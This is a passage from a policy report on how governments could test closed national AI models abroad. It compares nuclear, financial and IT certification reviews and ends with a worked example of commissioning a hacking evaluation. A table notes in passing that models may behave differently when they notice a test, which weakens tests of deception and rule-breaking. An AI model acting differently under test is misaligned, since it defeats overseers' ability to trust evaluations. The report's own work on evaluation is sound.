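The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, runs a similar service for governments. Its inspectors have a legal right to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but its safety reviewers come only by invitation. The best-known missions are those of its Operational Safety Review Teams:

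1. A government asks for a mission and agrees with the IAEA on what it will cover.
2. A team of international experts spends about three weeks at the plant and discusses its findings with the managers before it leaves.
3. The report goes to the government. After 90 days the IAEA makes it public unless the government asks it not to.
4. The team returns about 18 months later and judges whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress or made too little.

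The first mission went to South Korea's Kori plant in 1983, and more than 200 have followed. On return visits, the experts usually find that the plant has resolved most issues or is making progress on them. This is encouraging but not surprising, since a government that expected to ignore the advice would be less likely to invite a team. There is no record of when governments chose not to invite a mission, so a refusal rate cannot be calculated.

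Governments have also opened their nuclear security to foreign review. Since the 1990s, the IAEA has sent invited teams to examine how countries protect nuclear sites against theft and sabotage. The teams' reports are confidential. The United States hosted a team in 2013 and chose a research reactor at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, for the visit rather than a weapons plant. A host state could similarly offer foreign testers an older or less sensitive version of its sovereign model.

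### Japan before Fukushima

A review can also miss the main problem, because a visiting team that spends a couple of weeks with officials learns mostly what those officials tell it. In 2007 an IAEA mission examined Japan's nuclear regulator, which sat in the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team considered the regulator effectively independent, though it suggested that the law could make this clearer and asked Japan to clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

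In 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency review one in ten of the world's reactors over three years, chosen at random. Several governments with large nuclear industries resisted, and the action plan that members adopted that September only "strongly encouraged" them to host missions voluntarily. If the worst nuclear accident in 25 years did not persuade governments to accept uninvited safety reviewers, the possibility of an AI accident is unlikely to. Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, such as Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have to overcome the same reluctance.

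Nobody can say exactly how much these reviews have improved safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1990s, as WANO's programme grew, but better equipment, stricter regulators and longer experience could also explain this. Nearly all operators belong to WANO, so there is no control group.

### Financial crime evaluations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 governments created it in 1989. It has 40 members, including Russia, which it suspended in 2023, and with its regional partner bodies it covers more than 200 countries and territories. Members agree to evaluate one another:

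1. Assessors from other countries' ministries, financial regulators and police forces compare the country's laws with the FATF's 40 Recommendations.
2. They visit for two or three weeks and question officials, banks and others to judge how well the system works in practice, on 11 separate outcomes.
3. The country comments on drafts, and the members then discuss and adopt the report at a plenary meeting.
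4. The FATF publishes the report with its ratings. Each Recommendation gets one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant, and each outcome gets one of four, from high to low.
5. A country with poor ratings, such as 20 or more Recommendations that it met only partly or not at all under the rules of the round that began in 2014, normally has a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

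Banks treat customers in countries on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list with more suspicion, which makes transfers and loans slower and more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. Turkey was on the list from October 2021 to June 2024 and changed its rules to get off it. The FATF also keeps a black list for the worst cases, which has included Iran and North Korea for most of the time since about 2010. It asks its members to take countermeasures against both countries.

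These consequences have changed laws. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of assessed countries had satisfactorily put its Recommendations into law, up from 36 percent in 2012. It found much weaker performance in practice. Better laws also do not necessarily reduce money laundering, which nobody can measure well because criminals hide it.

Powerful countries can more easily ignore the findings. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. The United States has never been on the grey list. The list works by making banks wary of dealing with a country. That is less of a threat to the United States because other countries depend on its currency and banks.

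### The four-point comparison

The table compares the schemes on four points that would also matter for a sovereign model.

| Scheme | Who holds the secret? | Is the result public? | Did a stable common test exist first? | What does a refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Usually a private vendor | The certificate and a summary are; the laboratory's full report is not | Yes | Sales to governments that require a certificate |
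| OECD chemical data | Usually a private company | Each national regulator decides | Yes | Repeated tests abroad |
| WANO reviews | The plant operator | No | Partly; reviewers use shared standards but also their own judgement | Standing among other operators |
| IAEA safety missions | The operator and its government | Usually, unless the government objects | Partly, for the same reason | Nothing formal |
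| FATF evaluations | The government, police and banks | Yes, with ratings | Yes for laws; less so for results in practice | Possibly a place on the grey list and dearer finance |
| Foreign test of a closed sovereign model | The government and its developer | The two sides would have to agree | No | Nothing at present |

Governments accepted the firmest obligations when the secrets at stake were not their own. They took on a binding duty to use foreign chemical data because the data came from companies that wanted to sell their products. In reviews of their own nuclear security, they kept the right to decide which reviewers came, what they saw and usually who read the report. A closed sovereign model also involves a government's own secrets, so a host would probably expect similar rights.

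The FATF is the exception, since governments let foreigners judge their institutions in public. But its assessors mostly read laws and statistics and interview people, and they don't need to see open police files. Refusing an assessment is also expensive. A government that refused to let anyone test a model used only by its own ministries would lose nothing comparable, because the model would have no foreign customers.

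That would change if the government wanted to export the model. The US government generally requires Common Criteria certification for IT products in its national security systems, which gives vendors a reason to seek it. If several governments refused to buy a foreign model without a test they accepted, an exporter would have a similar reason to open its model to testing. A government that mainly wants independence from foreign suppliers would not care much about selling abroad.

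WANO keeps its peer review findings confidential, which encourages staff to be frank, but neighbours who would suffer in an accident can't read them. FATF publishes its ratings, which puts pressure on governments but also gives them a reason to argue over every grade. A host worried about national prestige would prefer confidential reviews like WANO's.

### Where the likeness to AI models fails

Nuclear reviewers take home only their notes and what they remember, which are not enough to build a power station, while an evaluator who holds a model's weights has the whole product. Knowledge of a reactor's weaknesses is also harder to misuse, because an attacker would usually have to get into the plant or its control systems, whereas anyone who can send a model a message can try to exploit its weaknesses.

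The parties' interests differ too. Power stations rarely compete for customers across borders, and an accident at one damages public support for all of them, so the visiting operator has a selfish reason to help the host improve. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers worldwide, and some of the governments behind the likely evaluators promote their own country's models.

Evaluators also have no agreed set of requirements to test a model against, and the Network's guidance on test methods is only a start. The Common Criteria works best when a product's claims form a list that an evaluator can check one by one, such as the encryption methods a firewall supports. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and its typical failures have to be discovered. Patel writes that it is unclear how to write a security requirement for such a component, or how an evaluator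 would check it.

Timing is the hardest difference to overcome. A Common Criteria certificate lasts five years, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 69 days after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, the developer would release about 26 versions during the life of one certificate, and could release several before a typical evaluation finished.

Like models, tests go out of date, as the UK institute found with Zero Energy. Once every strong model passes a test, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The OECD can update its chemical methods once a year and rely on the old ones in the meantime. Members of an AI arrangement would have to agree on new tests several times a year, and recognise results for a particular version of a model for a few months at most.

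Mutual recognition of testers would last longer than mutual recognition of their results. Poland's certification body remains competent when a vendor releases a new firewall, and Thailand's inspectors can keep inspecting laboratories as test methods change. AI safety institutes could evaluate one another in the same way, through shadow tests and repeated visits, and then rely on a partner's quick test of each new version. The institutes would still have to update their skills, because testing a model that can break into a defended network requires different skills from testing one that answers questions.

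## Testing on behalf of countries that lack an evaluator

Safety institutes could check one another's methods and then share the work of testing, but a country without an institute has no testers for the others to check. It could still use foreign results, as some members of the Common Criteria accept foreign certificates without issuing their own. If its national model is unpublished, the country would first have to find a foreign institute willing to test the model.

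Countries with sovereign models could save money by sharing tests instead of each building their own, because a good test is expensive to build but cheap to rerun. Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest hacking test, took five months to build, while 12 attempts at it cost about $2,000. Testers of closed models must also negotiate access each time, and a standard contract could reduce that work.

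### How much capacity there is

Few countries can test models well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Chinese research institutes and a Cambridge academic, rated 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 40 percent had stable arrangements for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and similar tests. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income, so the share worldwide is probably lower.

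Official budgets make it hard to tell how much testing an institute could do for other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it does not give the British institute's share. Current figures for the American, Singaporean, Japanese and Kenyan institutes do not appear to be public.

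*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the best comparison of institutes' budgets and staffing, though it is two years old. It put the typical annual budget at around $10 million and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30. Britain's budget was much larger, at about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The US government had requested an extra $47.7 million for 2025 to cover its institute and other AI work. Kenya had not yet said whether it would set up an institute.

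The tests that the institutes have run show more clearly what they could offer.

| Institute | Published work | Special access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Hacking, including attacks on whole networks; agents' behaviour; persuasion | Yes, with safeguards off |
| US | Hacking, biology, software, science, maths, jailbreaks | Yes, including unreleased models |
| Singapore | Safety in ten languages; fraud and data leaks by agents | Yes, in Google's sealed-processor trial |
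| Japan | Hacking (GLM-5.3); safety in Japanese | None reported |
| Kenya | Writing fraud and phishing tasks; translating and marking in Kiswahili | None reported |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what the Network's ten members did in its three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from marking answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. A country that borrows an evaluator would start out neither designing tests nor running them.

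Some institutes might have room for outside requests. Korea's institute and CAISI have each completed dozens of evaluations, although a quick benchmark takes far less work than a simulated attack on a network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the UK institute against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset.

The European Union already has one evaluator, the AI Office, for 27 countries, most of which have no institute in the Network. The European Commission has also promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The member states gave the AI Office its powers through a shared law, but that law exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes, so a member state could keep its most sensitive model away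 from the office.

### What governments have promised one another

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work together on standards, share more information and hold regular exchanges on new abilities, risks and test methods. Sensitive reports may go through Five Eyes channels. The two governments promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They give no deadline or budget and do not mention testing each other's national models. They hope common standards will lead to recognition of security practices, which is different from recognising test results.

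Earlier agreements were similar. CSIS lists an American-British memorandum from April 2024 on close cooperation, an American dialogue with the EU AI Office about developing evaluation tools, and British partnerships with Canada and France. The British and American institutes have cooperated most in practice, running parallel tests before release and jointly testing Kimi K3. Despite the memorandum, the White House asked companies to hold models back from Britain.

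On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He hopes that the G20, a group of large economies, will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. It has four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
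4. The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

The third aim could lead to foreign testing, but Burnham has not said who would choose the experts or whether the checks would apply to a government's own model. He also said he was opening up the UK institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help ensure the safety of frontier models. This is the most direct public offer to test for others, though he gave no price, terms or list of eligible countries. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

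The compact may be hard to agree on. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Britain does not yet require independent checks at home. It wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

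None of these published terms obliges a government to test another country's model or to open its own to testing. A country that wants help can ask for it, and the institute can say no.

### Which results could cross borders

The Network's guidance of July 2026 gives an idea of how much another country could rely on a borrowed result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and let software mark the answers. It advises them to:

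1. Decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure.
2. Choose tests that measure it and are neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart.
3. Adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report the score on another.
4. Record the model version, who is hosting it, all settings and whether the safeguards were on, and keep full logs from the model and from any automatic judge.
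5. Begin with small runs, read transcripts and compare early results with published scores.

The third step prevents an evaluator from tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the reported score. This works with 1,000 biology questions. If 250 are left for the score and the model gets 83 percent right, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so 8 to 12 would be left for the score. With ten tasks and a 50 percent success rate, the margin would be about 31 points. The Network cautions that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more, but good hacking tasks are scarce.

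The guidance leaves out much of what a host state would want to know. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, or whether a model can do specialist work to a professional standard. It also excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. It does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results.

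Based on this guidance and the joint exercises, the table estimates how far a second country could rely on each kind of result today.

| Result | Could another country rely on it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score on knowledge questions | Mostly, if it comes with settings and logs | The guidance covers it, and institutes have matched each other's scores |
| An agent's success at hacking | Partly, if it comes with transcripts | Faulty test environments can hide ability |
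| Strength of safeguards | Only for the attacks tried | A more skilled attacker may succeed |
| Tendency to deceive or break rules | Hardly | Models may behave differently when they notice a test |
| Human uplift | Case by case | It depends on who took part and what help they already had |
| Verdict that a model is safe enough | No | Institutes have not agreed how to interpret results |

A knowledge score is still useful for screening. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A country without an evaluator could therefore use a low score from a foreign institute to skip more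 expensive tests, provided the institute had tried hard to get a high one.

### What the report must contain

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry in the Network's series, proposes a minimum. Evaluators should report:

- what the test was for and which uses of the model it concerns
- what they measured and how, including any automatic marking and how far people checked it
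- the exact model or system and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest.

ISED wants almost every score to come with a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with other, similar questions. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 89 percent. A government with an alarm threshold of 80 percent could not tell from this test whether the model was above it. At the same 83 percent score, the test would need about 600 questions to raise the lower end of the interval to 80 percent.

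A foreign evaluator should also disclose whether its government promotes competing models. ISED asks only about an evaluator's relationship with the developer or deployer and its interests in the evaluation, but commercial rivalry between the two countries could also bias the result.

The ministry suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to the model's owner. The public version should leave out dangerous test questions and working jailbreaks. Trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and the owner may need full details of each weakness to fix it. A host government that has paid for its model should therefore get the most detailed version, even if it has no institute and is not in the Network.

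### Proposals for dividing the work

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to produce tests: governments write them, governments work with contractors, outside groups write them with grants, or AI companies write their own. It raises concerns about companies' conflicts of interest and notes that the line between developing a test and running it is sometimes blurred. A country that uses another's test therefore also adopts the judgements behind it, such as which hacking skills matter.

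CSIS recommends dividing the work unevenly. More mature institutes, such as the American, British and Singaporean ones, could do more while others contributed in specialised ways, and those that contributed more would have more say. CSIS wants the Network to be open to new members but suggests requiring a minimum level of expertise. Countries below that level could take part through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20. The requirement would keep the Network nimble, but it would exclude the countries that most need a tester from the group that decides how testing works.

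Scholefield and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, a treaty covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, their security and their developers' management, and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposals they review set the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, and the choice would determine how many sovereign models the treaty covered. Any state that signed would have to accept foreign oversight of its own model. Governments refused to make such oversight compulsory for reactor safety, even after Fukushima.

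In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a separate forum backed by China. It does not appear to offer members a testing service. The World Internet Conference recommends starting with joint evaluations and shared methods, then gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. This approach is close to what the Network's members are already doing.

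All these plans would make many countries depend on a few evaluators. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need freedom of judgement, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time. In the 12 African projects they studied, teams that designed tests without controlling the computers, money and model access never became more than partly independent. Private firms would not solve this, because the specialised auditing organisations counted by *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) are all in the United States and the United Kingdom. But a country with no evaluator is not independent either, since it has to rely on what its developers say about their own models. A test run by a foreign institute is better than that, especially if local staff help to run it.

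The evaluators might also share blind spots. Several institutes use Britain's Inspect software, and Singapore and Korea used the same model to mark their joint test. Shared methods make scores easier to compare, but they make a second institute's test less useful as a check. Suppose each of two institutes has a 20 percent chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If half of each one's misses come from a flaw in a test they share, both miss it about 11 percent of the time.

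Evaluators would probably serve their allies first. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An institute with that aim might turn down a country close to China, or use a test to draw it closer to Washington. Even a less political institute would have limited staff and have to choose whom to help.

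Nobody has settled who would pay for a wrong result. The host may leave a model poorly guarded if an institute misses a danger, or shelve an expensive project if it raises a false alarm. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently serve as certification, so it would be unlikely to guarantee a result. A host could ask for the right to see the logs, and for a free repeat test if the evaluator had made a mistake. An institute could promise these more easily than compensation.

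Accredited private firms are another option, since they could carry insurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation body could certify testing firms for work on critical infrastructure, and Singapore's governance framework includes an accreditation scheme as a future step. These schemes would mainly serve domestic needs, but a foreign government could hire the firms they accredit.

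### One request from start to finish

Suppose a middle-income country has paid a state-owned company to build a language model. The country's ministries use the model to answer letters and look for faults in government software. It has not published the weights and has no safety institute. It wants to know how much a stolen copy would help someone attack a computer network.

1. The host chooses an evaluator and a question. UK AISI treats which systems to test, when, and for which risks as basic choices in third-party testing. IAEA safety missions also begin with a government's invitation and an agreed scope. The host should ask about hacking only, because a broader request would take longer and expose more.

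2. The evaluator's government decides whether to accept. Burnham's offer is the nearest precedent, but it concerns frontier models, and a national model many months behind the leaders might not qualify. The White House's intervention in September 2026 showed that an institute's superiors can change its plans, so the host needs an answer from the government itself.

3. The two governments sign an agreement covering who sees the findings, what they publish, who pays for mistakes and when the evaluator may warn other countries. The British-Canadian partnership provides no template for this. METR's terms for Mythos 5.1, which left the final wording to METR, are a better starting point.

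4. The host chooses the level of access. A remote interface with the safeguards off is the simplest choice, and the UK institute used one for GPT-6.2 Astra. A sealed processor would hide more from both sides, as in Singapore's trial with Google, but somebody on the host's side would have to inspect the evaluator's code. Without an institute, the host might need a university team for that.

5. The evaluator and local staff prepare the tests. Kenya's work on the joint exercises is the model here, because its researchers wrote new tasks and marked answers in Kiswahili. The host's staff should also sit in on the runs, which would give the country its first people with experience of testing.

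6. The evaluator checks its set-up before trusting a low score. Unlike Japan's testers with GLM-5.3, it has no published scores for comparison. It can first run the same tests on an open-weight model with known results. That would expose faults in its own software, though not mistakes in how it runs the national model, for which it needs the host's engineers.

7. The evaluator runs the tests, with the precautions that the UK institute promised after its July 2026 incident. Both sides decide beforehand who may stop a run.

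8. The host decides what the result means. Suppose the model completes The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. Kimi K3 did equally well, and anyone can download it, so a stolen copy of the national model might add little to what criminals already have. The evaluator can supply this comparison, but the host has to decide how much to spend on guarding the weights.

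9. The evaluator writes the report. The host receives the full version and has time to respond, while the public gets only the main finding. The two governments could follow the IAEA's rule for anything more, and publish it unless the host objects.

10. The host decides when to test again. A national model may change more slowly than Anthropic's do, but further training could still make an old result useless. The host's newly experienced staff could repeat the simpler tests with free software such as Inspect, while the evaluator checked a sample. The evaluator would have to keep some questions to itself, or the developers could train the next version to pass.
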